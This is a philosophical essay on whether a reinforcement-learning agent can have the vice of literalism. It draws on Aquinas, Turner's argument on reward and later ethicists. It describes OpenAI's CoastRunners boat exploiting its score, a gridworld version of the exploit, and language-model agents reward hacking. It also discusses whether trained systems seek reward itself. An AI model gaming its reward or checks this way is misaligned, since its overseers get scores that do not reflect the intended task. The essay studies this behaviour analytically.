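Aquinas cites the fact that all animals of one nature act in the same way as evidence that animals do not choose. He makes this argument most fully in the *Summa contra Gentiles* (translated into English as *Of God and His Creatures*). In his examples, all swallows build their nests alike, and every spider spins the same web as the rest of its kind. He takes this to show that nature moves them and that they have no art of their own.

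Swallows supposedly all act alike, but two machines with the same design and reward function can learn different policies, because training usually starts from random settings and the learner tries some actions by chance. One robot arm might learn to flip its block and another to tip it against something. If a shared design is the machine's equivalent of a shared nature, then machines lack the uniformity that Aquinas uses as evidence.

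One could get it back by saying that a machine's nature is its trained policy, since two copies of one policy will respond alike, apart from any built-in randomness. But the same reasoning would wrongly give different natures to a dog that fetches sticks and a dog that runs away from them.

Dogs like these came up in an argument between the fourteenth-century theologians Adam Wodeham and Gregory of Rimini, which Oelze reconstructs. Wodeham thought that animals perceive and react without judging. He said that animals of the same species can react differently to the same thing because they have different memories of it. Gregory objected that a single animal will go for a piece of bread at one time and ignore it at another. Its memory of bread has presumably not changed, so he thought that it must judge each time whether to eat. Wodeham answered that people also do many things without judging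 first, such as scratching an itchy head. Oelze suggests that hunger could work like the itch, in which case an animal that has eaten enough will ignore the bread without judging anything.

Gregory seems to have had the stronger argument about bread, at least if Wodeham could appeal only to memory. But neither thought varied behaviour showed that animals have reason in the human sense. Even the judgments Gregory attributed to animals concern only this piece of bread, here and now. Wodeham's point about memory applies almost unchanged to machines, because separately trained policies have different histories, which together with chance are enough to explain why they behave differently.

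Aquinas argues only that things which all act in the same way do not choose. If machines vary, his argument does not apply to them, but this does not show that they choose unless only choice could make them vary. Sameness is not very strong evidence anyway, since competent accountants all add up a column in the same way, and they are certainly reasoning.

Aquinas has a better argument in *De veritate*, one that does not depend on how alike animals are. Controlling one's actions requires controlling one's judgment about what to do, which requires being able to judge that judgment. Only reason can reflect on its own act in this way, considering both the things it judges and the standard it judges them by. An animal may judge well, but it does not know the basis of its judgment, so it can't ask whether that basis is sound.

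A learning machine can judge its own judgments only by the standard of its reward function. The learning procedure corrects a policy according to the reward it produced. Setting aside systems that can say in words what a task is for, nothing in such a machine can examine the reward function itself and find it inadequate. The can-collecting robot may learn precisely how often the risk of a flat battery is worth taking when the penalty is three points, but it has no way to assess whether three points is the right penalty.

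## The CoastRunners boat

In December 2016, OpenAI described a real program with the same limitation as the textbook's can-collecting robot. The company was training programs to play games, including CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and OpenAI's program learned from that score.

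Training led the program to an isolated lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over. The boat turned in a large circle there, timing its movement to reach the targets just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

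The CoastRunners example is nearly ten years old, and the program was much simpler than current systems. Researchers still use simplified copies of the race. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put language models into one without telling them the goal. GPT-5-mini fell into a two-square loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

### Why training finds the loop

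OpenAI gives no point values, so the calculation below uses invented numbers, chosen to reproduce the 20 percent gap.

Suppose that each target is worth 10 points and that a session lasts 120 seconds. A boat that races well finishes in 100 seconds and hits 50 targets on the way. Its points stop when it crosses the line, so its total is

50 × 10 = 500.

Another boat takes 30 seconds to reach the lagoon, hits 6 targets on the way, and circles for the remaining 90 seconds. Each circle takes 5 seconds and knocks over three targets, so it completes 18 circles and its total is

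(6 × 10) + (18 × 3 × 10) = 60 + 540 = 600.

The circling boat earns 6 points a second in the lagoon, against 5 for the racing boat. It would still score more if it earned only 5 a second, with 60 + 450 = 510 points, because the racing boat stops earning points when it finishes. It could also lose three whole circles to fires and collisions and still end up 10 points ahead. A fire lowers the total only through the targets the boat misses because of it.

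This explains why the loop scores well, but not how a program with no plan comes to adopt it. OpenAI does not describe the training step by step, but it probably went something like this. At first the boat moves more or less at random and occasionally hits a target, and the learning procedure makes the actions that preceded the hit more likely. On most of the course the next target is further along, and a boat that can hardly steer will usually miss it. In the lagoon the targets keep reappearing near the boat, so a clumsy turn soon brings another reward. The learning procedure makes that turn more likely, and the boat gets better at it. Reaching the finishing line takes a long run of good steering, and in the invented game crossing it earns nothing.

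A bonus for finishing might not have helped. A 150-point bonus would raise the total for racing to 650, more than the loop earns. But a boat that had already learned the loop would have to leave the lagoon, earn less for a while, and finish the course at least once before the bonus could affect its policy. Training can therefore end in the loop even when another policy would earn more.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a tiny version of the race. The track is a ring of eight squares around a wall, and alternate squares have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent has 100 steps. It loses 1 point for each step and gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow square in the direction of the arrow. The researchers want it to complete laps, so a separate performance score, hidden from the agent, counts clockwise movement and subtracts anticlockwise movement.

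An agent that sails clockwise gains 2 points on its first step (3 for the arrow, less 1 for the step), loses 1 on the next, and keeps alternating until it has gone round the track twelve and a half times and scored a total of 50. An agent that steps on and off a single arrow square receives the same rewards in the same order, so it also ends with 50, without making any progress round the track.

Leike and colleagues ask how the agent is "supposed to know" that stepping back and forth is not an equally valid way to get reward. If it has only the reward to go on, it can't know. They admit that it can seem unfair to evaluate an agent on a performance function it does not observe. They would ideally like an agent to infer charitably what its designers meant, but the two learning programs they tested had no mechanism for doing so.

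Their track still produces the same behaviour. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) explains that an agent that trains on the arrow points alone "discovers the exploit by itself". The researchers needed ten boats that behaved well on the track, so they trained them on the hidden score.

### Was the score a rule addressed to the boat?

Nobody can be guilty of following a rule too literally unless someone has addressed the rule to them. OpenAI writes as if it had addressed goals to AI agents, since it hopes to specify goals in a way that the agents can't misinterpret, but an agent that doesn't interpret its goals can't misinterpret them either.

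Aquinas, in *Are natural contingent things subject to the eternal law?*, says that human law reaches only rational creatures. A command imprints a rule on another person's mind, and he can then act from it. Nobody can do this to a non-rational thing, however completely he controls it. Aquinas attributes whatever happens when people use such things to the people who move them. On this view, OpenAI used a score to move the boat, and the boat went where OpenAI did not want it to go. The boat did not keep a rule too strictly, because OpenAI had not given it one.

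Aquinas's reason is that non-rational creatures "do not move themselves". This is hard to reconcile with his view that animals do move themselves, in a limited way. He probably means that they do not direct their movements by a judgment they control. That is enough for his conclusion about law, because a dog that moves itself still can't understand a statute.

The same article could also support the opposite argument. An objector says that a law must be promulgated, or announced, and that one can announce things only to rational beings, so it seems that natural things cannot be subject to God's law. Aquinas replies that God imprints an inner principle of action on natural things, and that this serves the same purpose as promulgation does for people. For example, God makes heavy bodies such that they fall, rather than telling them to fall. Training also puts an inner principle of action into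 a program. Perhaps, by training the boat, OpenAI promulgated the score to it in the only way possible.

Aquinas would reject this. He describes only God as imprinting such principles on nature. In CCEL's *Whether natural contingents are subject to the eternal law?*, an older translation of the same article, he says that irrational creatures are not "obedient to human reason". They obey divine reason, much as the parts of the body move at reason's command without sharing in reason.

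That answer is less convincing for trained machines than for stones. Someone in the thirteenth century could throw a stone but could not give it a new tendency. Engineers who train a policy produce a tendency that lasts after training ends, and Aquinas himself allows that people can accustom animals to new behavior. It seems fair to grant that people can sometimes imprint an inner principle on a thing that lacks reason.

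Even so, this would not give the boat a rule that it could take too literally. According to Aquinas, non-rational things come under the eternal law because God's providence moves them, not because they understand his commands. A law that works this way has no wording for the thing it moves, so a stone cannot keep to the letter of its heaviness while defeating its purpose.

Training imprinted a policy in the boat, but the scoring rule stayed outside it. If imprinting counts as promulgation, then the law the boat received was to do whatever its policy disposes it to do, which in the lagoon means circling. The boat does exactly that, so the argument from imprinting implies either that the boat has no rule or that it has one it has not broken in letter or in spirit.

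### Does the boat follow the score?

People who call the boat a literalist usually assume that it was trying to get points. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that this does not follow from its having learned from points. In his view, reward changes a policy by making certain actions more likely in certain situations, and over time it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". The agent need not represent the reward, let alone want it. He thinks the word "reward" misleads people and suggests "cognition-updater" instead.

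Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the policy led to that, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. If the walls were blue every time, nobody would expect the robot to end up caring about blue walls, and Turner sees no better reason for the common expectation that it will end up caring about the button.

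One objection is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner agrees, but says it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In the lagoon, points always came with hitting targets, so training would favour a policy that steers towards targets as much as one that somehow steers towards points. He also mentions evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes without making that their aim.

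The gridworld race supports his view. The agent that sails laps and the agent that steps back and forth receive the same rewards, so if they are aiming at different things, the reward can't explain the difference. In each case, the reward strengthened what the agent was already doing.

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. OpenAI reports no such test on the boat, but someone could run one by leaving the targets in the lagoon after training and disconnecting them from the score. The boat would presumably keep hitting them, since its policy would not have changed. If someone then removed the targets too and the boat kept circling, it would be hard to argue that it had been aiming even at the targets.

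Theorems guarantee that some learning methods eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. Turner answers that these theorems don't apply to realistic agents, because they require the agent to try every action, and an agent that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. This is less persuasive for a video game, where a boat can catch fire and keep going. But even if the theorems applied to the boat, they would show only that its behaviour earns the most reward, and a policy can do that without containing any idea of reward.

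The essay drew many replies. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued that if a system understands the world well enough, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to do better than trying to complete the task, so training will tend to produce reward-seeking policies. Steve Byrnes thought the outcome was hard to predict, because reward and task completion usually go together early in training, and an agent might come to want either or both. He was also reluctant to generalize about reinforcement learners because they vary so much. A later forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, grew out of the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms.

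Turner narrowed his claim in 2023, adding a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of how the world will respond. OpenAI does not say which method it used for the boat. Still, Christiano's objection is about systems with a sophisticated understanding of their situation, which nobody has suggested the boat had. Turner's description seems more likely to be right about a simple game-playing program than about the powerful future systems that most of the replies discuss.

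The most useful comment here is Richard Ngo's recommendation to ask separately what the learning algorithm optimizes and what the policy optimizes, rather than what "the agent" optimizes, since "the agent" could mean either. The learning algorithm does adjust the policy towards more reward. If the scoring rule governs anything, it governs that procedure, which produced the boat's behavior in the lagoon.

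The boat is still a case of specification gaming. In a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner explains that his essay was about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake, not systems that find unintended solutions. One reader replied that the two seem practically equivalent, except in the rare situation where a system could overwrite its own reward. That may be true for someone repairing a faulty reward function, but the distinction matters more for a charge of literalism, because a literalist is supposed to follow the letter, and behaviour can fit a rule without following it. A show dog fits the breed standard because generations of breeders selected for it. The standard explains the shape of the dog's ears, but the dog isn't following it. If Turner is right, the boat fits the scoring rule in much the same way.

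If he is wrong and the boat was seeking points, it sought them as a sheep seeks grass, without knowing them as an end. That is imperfect voluntariness at best. The dispute therefore affects whether "following the letter" describes the boat well, but not whether the boat is to blame.

### Purpose, control, habit and result

OpenAI writes that the boat got its score "despite" the fires and collisions. A human player would see the fires as a sign that something was going badly wrong. Nothing suggests that the boat did, since a fire could affect its training only by affecting its points. The boat did not know the purpose that its circling defeated and had no capacity to know it, so its lack of knowledge was nescience rather than culpable ignorance.

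OpenAI also suggests that a very small amount of feedback from people watching the boat might have stopped it from going round in circles. That sounds plausible, but it would have changed the boat's behaviour without teaching it what a race is. Likewise, the ten well-behaved boats on the gridworld track complete laps because their training rewarded laps, and they understand racing no better than the agent that steps back and forth. It would be odd to blame that agent for missing the point and say that the others had grasped it.

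The boat had control in an engineer's sense. It steered precisely enough to reach three targets just as they reappeared, and nothing outside it kept it in the lagoon. It would have sailed out if its policy had selected different actions. But blame requires the power to hold back, which for Aquinas depends on knowing an end as an end. Skilful steering is not evidence of that knowledge, because a hawk also steers precisely and, on his account, lacks it.

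The circling looks more like a habit. It came from repetition, it was stable, and the boat did it again and again. But someone with a habit in Aquinas's strict sense can leave it unused, and the boat could not set its policy aside. (Some theories ask less of a vice than this, and on those the boat might have one without being to blame for anything.)

The boat's behaviour defeated the purpose, since a boat that never finishes has not raced, and this is the only condition the boat clearly meets. But the purpose belongs to people. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* treats the exploitation of a faulty reward as a property of three things taken together: the trained model, the reward function it was trained on, and a "true" reward function that somebody assumes. Without that assumed function, the boat's high score would not count as exploitation.

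Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to something else. The targets in CoastRunners were at best a means, because in ordinary play hitting them goes along with making progress round the course. The confusion of means with ends was in the reward function before the boat took any action. A human literalist may well confuse the two himself, by caring so much about a rule that he forgets what it was for, but the boat never knew what the targets were for and so could not forget it.

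### A human player in the same lagoon

A man playing CoastRunners could also find the lagoon and circle there for points, often on fire. A recording of his boat might look exactly like one of the program's. But he knows that the game is a race, and he would probably laugh if asked whether he was winning. He also reads the score and wants it to go up, so if Turner is right about the program, only the man is really following the scoring rule.

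That is not enough to make him a literalist. If he is alone at home and wants to see how high the score will go, he hasn't bound himself to anything. The game's makers presumably hoped that players would race, but their hope doesn't bind everyone who buys a copy. He would also do nothing wrong in a contest whose organisers wanted the highest score by any route, because there the letter and the purpose agree. And if he worked for the developers and circled to show them the loophole, he would be helping them.

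Things are different if he has agreed to race. Suppose he and a friend are racing each other on separate machines. They can't see each other's boats, so they agree that the higher score wins, and both understand the score as a way of telling who raced better. He goes straight to the lagoon, gets 600 points to his friend's 500, and announces that he has won. He and his friend made the rule for each other, he knows what it was for, and he could have steered back to the course at any moment. What he did made the race pointless. This is literalism, though over something very small, because he keeps to the words of the agreement and uses them to get out of what he agreed to do.

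This one act is literalist, but it doesn't show that he has the vice, which requires a settled disposition to treat agreements this way. If he plays fair with his friend every other evening, he has probably given in to temptation once.

He might say he wasn't sure whether the lagoon was allowed. Aquinas tells people in doubt to keep to the letter or consult whoever is in charge, so an honest doubt could excuse him. But here the person to consult is his friend, and a boat race is not so urgent that he can't send a message. If he doesn't ask because he expects the answer to be no, he is like the keeper who sent the sword out with a servant to avoid seeing its owner.

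A child playing the same game might think the only aim is to score points. She resembles the program more closely than the man does, since she hasn't grasped the purpose either. But if someone tells her that it's a race and she is supposed to finish it, she may turn the boat round even though the scoring hasn't changed. Telling OpenAI's program the same thing would have had no effect, and someone would have had to change its reward or its training instead.

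OpenAI expects the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. If so, most of the human players the program outscored by 20 percent were probably racing, and they scored lower partly because they understood what the game was for.

### Failure without blame

Like the robot arm that flipped its block, the boat was very good at what training inclined it to do, but it did not do what its designers wanted.

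The designers' purpose is the better standard for judging the boat, for two reasons from Aquinas. First, his comparison of human art with God's makes it sensible to judge a made thing by what its makers were trying to make. A clock that runs smoothly but shows the wrong time is a bad clock. Second, if whatever people bring about by using non-rational things counts as their own doing, then the boat's circling is part of a human action, and human reason is the right standard for it.

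By that standard, the boat's movement in the lagoon was a failure of the same general kind as a limp, because people had set it going for an end that it did not reach. Whether the failure counts as literalism depends partly on how the word is defined. It looks like literalism to an observer, but nobody had addressed a rule to the boat, and it may not have been following one.

The boat is not to blame, because an agent can be blamed only for an act it had dominion over, and the boat had no dominion over its acts. This verdict depends on the claim that the boat could not know an end as an end, and there is no evidence that this program could. The verdict would hold even if Turner were wrong about reward and Aquinas were wrong that only God can imprint a principle of action on a thing without reason.

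The AI Incident Database's entry on the boat, *Incident 65*, partly agrees with this verdict. It lists OpenAI as both the system's developer and the party harmed, although OpenAI called the behaviour harmless and amusing. It classes the problem as one of "specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match what its designers intended. Other labels, assigned by a machine, describe the intent as "unintentional" but name the AI as the main cause and place the case under AI "pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Aquinas could accept that the boat was a cause, as a lame leg is the cause of a limp. He would be less likely to accept "its own goals", because the boat had not set itself any goal and could not have given one up.

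## Whether a thing can have a vice without being to blame

People who keep horses speak of "stable vices". A horse shut in for too long may start biting the edge of its manger or swaying from side to side, sometimes for hours. Nobody thinks the horse is guilty of anything. "Vice" here means a bad, settled way of behaving, and the boat that circles in its lagoon seems to have one too.

Even if the boat is not to blame for anything it did, it might still have the vice of literalism in a sense of "vice" that doesn't involve blame. Aquinas recognises such a sense, and several modern philosophers set weaker conditions for having a vice, or for being a moral agent, than he usually does.

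### The wide sense of "vice"

In *Of Vice And Sin Considered In Themselves*, an objector points out that people use the word "vice" for a bad disposition in anything, even a limb. Aquinas accepts this usage and builds on it, defining a thing's vice as the lack of a disposition that befits its nature. He quotes Augustine, who said that whatever a thing lacks for its natural perfection may be called a vice, and Cicero, who used the word for a body whose parts do not fit together well.

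Aquinas adds that people "vituperate" a thing because of this unfitness. Augustine derived the word from the Latin for "vice", and it means to find fault with something, such as a knife that won't hold an edge. Finding fault seems weaker than blame in Aquinas's strict sense, which imputes an act to someone who had control over it. A thing could therefore have a vice, and people could rightly find fault with it, without its being to blame.

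Whether the boat has a vice of this kind depends on its nature. Aquinas says that a thing's nature is chiefly the form that makes it the kind of thing it is, which in human beings is the rational soul. A computer program may not have a nature at all. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, describes AI systems as sophisticated aggregates of parts with only an accidental unity, whose goals come from outside. On this view, a program has only whatever good somebody gives it, unlike a tree, which has a good of its own.

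If the program's nature is to get points, as its training shaped it to do, then circling suits that nature and racing would be the vice. Aquinas also says that natural powers act of necessity, so their acts go wrong only when the power itself is impaired, as when a defect in the seed produces a malformed animal. But nothing in the program was broken, and nothing was wrong with the boat's steering.

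The other candidate is its makers' purpose, by which the circling already counted as a failure. Aquinas comes close to this when he says that an irregularity in something made by art goes against the art that made it. If OpenAI wanted a boat that raced, a settled disposition to circle is irregular in this sense, and the boat has a vice in the way a slow clock does.

But a vice like this, unlike lameness, depends on what people want. OpenAI later used the boat as an example of a faulty reward function, and the circling was ideal for that purpose. If purpose fixes an artefact's nature, the boat had a vice while people wanted a racer and lost it when they wanted an illustration, although its policy had not changed. A lame horse stays lame even if its owner finds a use for it. Tying the boat's nature to its original purpose would stop the vice from changing with people's wishes, but then an identical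 program trained from the start to demonstrate the loophole would have no vice.

In Aquinas's wide sense of the word, the boat can therefore have a vice, but so can a slow clock. Nobody would call the clock a literalist, so this sense gives no reason to call the boat's vice literalism.

### Traits that do harm

The philosopher Julia Driver reaches a wide notion of vice through a different argument. In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), she argues that a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces good effects, and a vice is one that systematically produces bad effects. She rejects the Aristotelian view that a virtuous person has to know what is good, and offers modesty as a counterexample. On her account, a modest person underrates himself, which he could not do if he knew exactly how good he was. If at least one virtue depends on ignorance, then knowledge can't be what all the virtues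 share, and she proposes that they share good effects instead.

This supports the case against the boat. If a trait can be a virtue in someone who doesn't know what is good about it, then presumably a trait can be a vice in something that doesn't know what is bad about it. The boat could then have the vice of literalism even though it doesn't understand racing.

On Driver's theory, the boat may be too harmless to have a vice. The vessels it rammed were pictures in a game, and OpenAI found its behaviour amusing. The same policy steering a real boat round a harbour would do damage every day, so it could be a vice there but not in the game. Driver would probably accept this, since she thinks the value of a trait depends on its actual effects.

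The policy would also have to count as a character trait. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Jen Semler (2025) points out that if "moral agent" meant anything that causes a bad outcome, it would include a patch of ice that a pedestrian slips on. Driver avoids this result because ice has no character, but that requires an account of what makes a disposition a character trait. If a character trait must belong to a mind, the boat probably can't have a vice, whatever effects its policy has.

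Suppose that a policy does count, and imagine a second program that also steers a boat in circles round the harbour, but only because a programmer typed a minus sign in the wrong place. No score had any part in producing this program. It rams the same boats, never arrives, and has an equally stable disposition, so if vices were defined only by their effects, both programs would have the same one. Yet nobody would call the mistyped program literal-minded, so the damage can't be what makes "literalism" a tempting word for the trained boat.

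### Vices that nobody chose

Philosophers who study intellectual vices, such as dogmatism and closed-mindedness, have a particular reason to separate vice from blame. People often pick up these traits from parents or propagandists, long before they can resist. A boy whose teachers have drilled him in dogmatism since infancy is still dogmatic, even though he is hardly to blame for it.

In *Vices of the Mind* (2019), Quassim Cassam defines an intellectual vice as a character trait, attitude or way of thinking that systematically gets in the way of gaining, keeping or sharing knowledge, and that is blameworthy "or otherwise reprehensible". This definition allows us to call the boy's dogmatism a vice and criticise him for it without blaming him for having it.

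The boat has something a little like closed-mindedness, because its circling keeps it from the experience that would correct it, such as earning a bonus for finishing. But it is hard to see what is reprehensible about this. The boy's dogmatism reflects badly on how he thinks, and he may one day notice it and be embarrassed. There is no thinking behind the boat's loop, so the fault lies with the scoring, and perhaps with the training.

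Heather Battaly describes the general difficulty in *Vice Epistemology Has a Responsibility Problem* (2019). An account of intellectual vice that demands too much responsibility leaves out things like implicit bias, which people do not choose, while one that demands too little counts poor eyesight as a vice. In her work on vice, she distinguishes dispositions that merely have bad effects from those that express a person's own bad motives or values, and she allows that people may have no control over how they acquire bad motives. The boat could have a vice of the first kind, but so could weak eyes. The circling could express bad values only if the boat had values, and the only thing that looks like a set of values is the reward function, which was never part of the policy.

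### Blame without control

Robert Adams (1985) also challenges the view that the boat is blameless, arguing in *Involuntary Sins* that people can be to blame for things they did not control. He starts from the saying of Jesus that anyone who is angry with his brother without cause is liable to judgment. Most people agree that senseless or exaggerated anger deserves blame. But most also believe that we answer only for what is voluntary, and anger generally isn't. Adams gives up the second belief.

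One might say that anger is bad only because it tends to lead to bad actions. *Adams, Robert Merrihew* (2013), a reader's notes on the article, summarises Adams's answer that a person's self-righteousness can be offensive even if everything they do is exemplary. In *The virtue of faith* (1984), he had already argued that people can deserve praise or blame for their beliefs, though beliefs aren't voluntary either. Aquinas would disagree with much of this, since he thinks that nobody incurs demerit for a disposition alone.

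If Adams is right, showing that the boat could not have refrained does not by itself clear it of blame. But all his examples are states of mind that are about something, such as anger at a brother or self-righteousness about one's own merits. Later in the article he limits direct responsibility to states of this sort in people whose experience is rich enough for them to appreciate what is ethically at stake. That would presumably excuse a baby in a rage, and it certainly excuses the boat, which had no way to find out what racing means to anyone.

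So the boat is still not to blame, but for a different reason. For Aquinas, an agent that can't know an end as an end also lacks the control that blame requires. Adams's argument suggests that the boat would be blameless even if it had that control, because it couldn't have appreciated what it was doing.

### Moral agents without minds

The theory that most readily counts machines as moral agents comes from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They want to discuss the morality of machines without first settling whether machines have minds, an approach they call "mind-less morality". In their sense, a moral agent need not have free will, mental states or responsibility.

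"On the Morality of Artificial Agents" defines agency relative to a level of abstraction, the set of features an observer has chosen to look at. At a given level, something is an agent if it responds to stimuli by changing its state, can also change its state without a stimulus, and can change the rules by which it changes. On this account, morality is a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. People can hold an evil agent accountable in a limited way, by correcting, disconnecting or deleting it, without treating it as responsible.

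The boat plausibly passes the test for agency while it is training. It reacts to the game, it keeps moving when nothing around it has changed, and it changes how it responds as rewards come in. When training ends, its policy stops changing, so on most descriptions the boat stops being a moral agent at about the time it becomes very good at circling. Floridi and Sanders could reply that an observer may choose a level of abstraction that includes the learning procedure, but then the agent includes that procedure as well as the boat.

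The boat's moral character depends on the threshold. It is evil if the threshold is finishing within five minutes, but good if the threshold is a score that a good human player would reach. Since one violation is enough for evil, a boat that raced well for a year and failed to finish once would also be evil. This test is no use for identifying a vice, which is a settled disposition, because it treats a single slip and a lifelong habit alike.

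It is also hard to use this theory to convict anything of literalism, because a threshold on measurable features is itself the letter of a rule. Suppose someone picks a threshold because it usually goes along with what people want, and a machine respects it in every action while ruining what they wanted. By the theory's definition, that machine is morally good. An observer could add a second threshold to stand for the purpose, as the designers of the gridworld race did with their hidden score, and say that the machine respects the first and violates the second. But the second threshold is still only a number, though a better-chosen one, and a cleverer machine might satisfy it too while still defeating the purpose.

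### What the replies leave standing

Semler agrees with Floridi and Sanders that an agent can do wrong without being responsible. Their example is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother. Hers include Lennie in *Of Mice and Men*, a man with a severe cognitive impairment who unintentionally kills animals and eventually a person. Lennie knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. Semler calls him a "deontic" moral agent, meaning that his acts can be morally wrong. A "responsible" moral agent is also accountable for its acts.

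If the boat were like Lennie, it could do wrong without being to blame. But Semler requires even a deontic agent to have moral concepts and to be capable of intentional action, which takes mental states such as beliefs and desires. A lion that kills a gazelle has done nothing wrong because it has no moral concepts. A toddler who shares his toys only to get more playtime doesn't qualify either, since he would refuse to share if refusing got him more. A program that completes laps because laps earn reward is in much the same position, except that the toddler, unlike the program, wants to play.

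Semler argues that existing reinforcement learning systems have no mental states, partly because they stop learning once training ends. If chess gained a new rule, she says, the chess program AlphaZero would keep breaking it however many games it lost, while a human player would learn. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that a system that can no longer learn lacks beliefs. A man with severe amnesia might never learn the new rule either, and he could still believe the old ones. Her conclusion about the boat doesn't need this argument, though, because nothing suggests that the boat had any moral concepts.

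Semler adds that when people say a malfunctioning computer is doing the wrong thing, they mean only that it isn't doing what its function requires. This is very close to Aquinas's irregular work of art. She doesn't object to finding fault in that sense, but she doesn't think it is a moral evaluation.

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, holds that human beings are truly moral agents and machines are not. The Vatican also brought together a group of theologians, philosophers and ethicists, the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture. Their *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on the note and argues that an AI can neither refuse its task nor choose a different one: "The ends are never at stake, only the means." They also argue that an AI lacks a conscious inner life. Semler, by contrast, thinks that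 moral agency doesn't require consciousness, so a future machine might meet her conditions for it but not theirs.

Other Thomists look for a middle way. Tabaczek offers a "thin" definition of virtue as a stable and reliable disposition to exercise some power, which helps perfect the agent that has it. A program that corrects spelling might meet this definition if it learned to recognise words missing from its dictionary, even though its maker had set the goal. It cannot have human virtue in the full sense, partly because that involves understanding first principles and, for the moral virtues, emotion. Tabaczek suggests speaking of "artificial" or "machine-based" virtues instead. A medical system that judged well about a patient's therapy could have machine-based prudence.

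If there are machine-based virtues, there should be machine-based vices. But the thin definition of virtue requires a disposition that perfects the agent, which raises the old question of what would perfect a boat. If the measure is points, the boat's circling is a machine-based virtue.

Ximian Xu, in *How Virtuous Can Artificial Intelligence Become?* (2024), discusses a proposed "artificial moral advisor" that would question people facing moral dilemmas, much as Socrates did. Xu thinks it could have only "delegated virtues", whose purpose its designers supply. It would have no soul for a virtue to belong to, and it could not be directed to God as its ultimate end. Xu also quotes a passage in which Aquinas says that natural powers fixed on one act are called virtues, as when people used to speak of the virtue of a herb. A trained policy whose responses are fixed looks more like one of these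 powers than like a habit, and any vice it has is probably like that of a spoiled herb.

Xu borrows a distinction between delegating to somebody who shares one's values and delegating through instructions detailed enough to cover every situation that might come up. Designers have to delegate to AI in the second way. In CoastRunners the instructions consisted of a score, which did not rule out circling in the lagoon and in fact awarded points for it. It would be strange to call the result a delegated vice, because nobody at OpenAI had delegated circling. They had tried to delegate racing, but the score did not convey that aim.

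### Literalism or a harmful tendency

None of these theories explains why the trained boat seems more like a literalist than the program with the misplaced minus sign. The difference lies in how they came about. The trained boat circles because circling in the lagoon scored well, which satisfied the letter of the scoring rule but defeated its purpose. One could therefore define a lesser kind of literalism as a settled disposition that a thing has because acting that way satisfied the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. This definition would cover the trained boat but not the mistyped program, and it would not require anyone to blame either of them.

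This is the best case for saying that the boat has the vice, but it leaves out that human literalists adjust when the letter of a rule changes. If lawmakers reworded the law of deposits, a pedantic keeper would follow the new wording. The trained boat would go on hitting the targets even if someone rescored them at minus ten points each, because its disposition is to circle and the scoring rule affected it only during training.

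If the learning procedure were still running, the circling would probably fade under the new scoring and be replaced by some other way of getting points. So it is the boat together with its training that follows the letter of the scoring when the scoring changes. Semler quotes a similar idea from researchers at DeepMind, who define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. They count reinforcement learners as agents only when the process that created them is included.

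If the lesser kind of literalism belongs to anything, it belongs to the whole training arrangement, which tends to find whatever the score rewards, whether or not anyone wanted it. The boat by itself has only a tendency that would be harmful in a harbour but is harmless in a game. The training arrangement, however, also included the people who chose the score, and they knew what a race was.

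## The people who chose the score

The makers of CoastRunners decided what players would get points for, and researchers at OpenAI later used those points to train a program to steer the boat. The two groups were making different things for different users, but it is easy to blame them together because the word "designers" fits both.

The game's makers designed it for people, and anyone who starts it can tell from the course, rival boats and finishing line that it is a race. The score could therefore leave out finishing and give players something extra to do on the way. The three reappearing targets in the lagoon may have been an oversight, or a bonus for players who strayed off the course. Either way, the game works well enough because its players mostly race.

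OpenAI's researchers write that they assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Because of this assumption, they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark, a set of tests of how well learning systems play racing games. They used the score both to train the program and to grade it, and it worked badly for both. The grading may be the more embarrassing failure for a laboratory, since a test of racing should not rank a circling boat above people who finish the course.

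Krakovna and colleagues tell the story slightly differently. They write that the agent received a shaping reward, an extra reward that engineers give for intermediate steps when the final goal alone is hard to learn from. If so, somebody chose those points to help a program race. But OpenAI, which ran the experiment, mentions only the game's own score. On that account, the researchers applied a rule that worked for people to a program, rather than writing a bad rule themselves. The rule did not need to tell players to finish the race because they already wanted to, but the program had no such wish.

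### Craft error and moral fault

In *Whether a human action deserves praise or blame*, an objector says that nobody blames a craftsman for making something bad, since he can make good things or bad ones as he likes. Aquinas replies that the blame depends on which end the craftsman has missed. A craft aims at a particular end that someone has thought up, while morality concerns the general end of all human life. If a carpenter tries to make a sturdy chair and it wobbles, he has missed his particular end, and people blame him as a carpenter. If he makes a wobbly chair on purpose and passes it off as sturdy, they blame him as a man.

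By this standard, OpenAI's researchers made a craft error. They wanted a program that raced and a test that measured racing, but got neither. Nothing suggests that they intended to produce bad work, and they deceived nobody, since they published the result themselves in a post about faulty reward functions.

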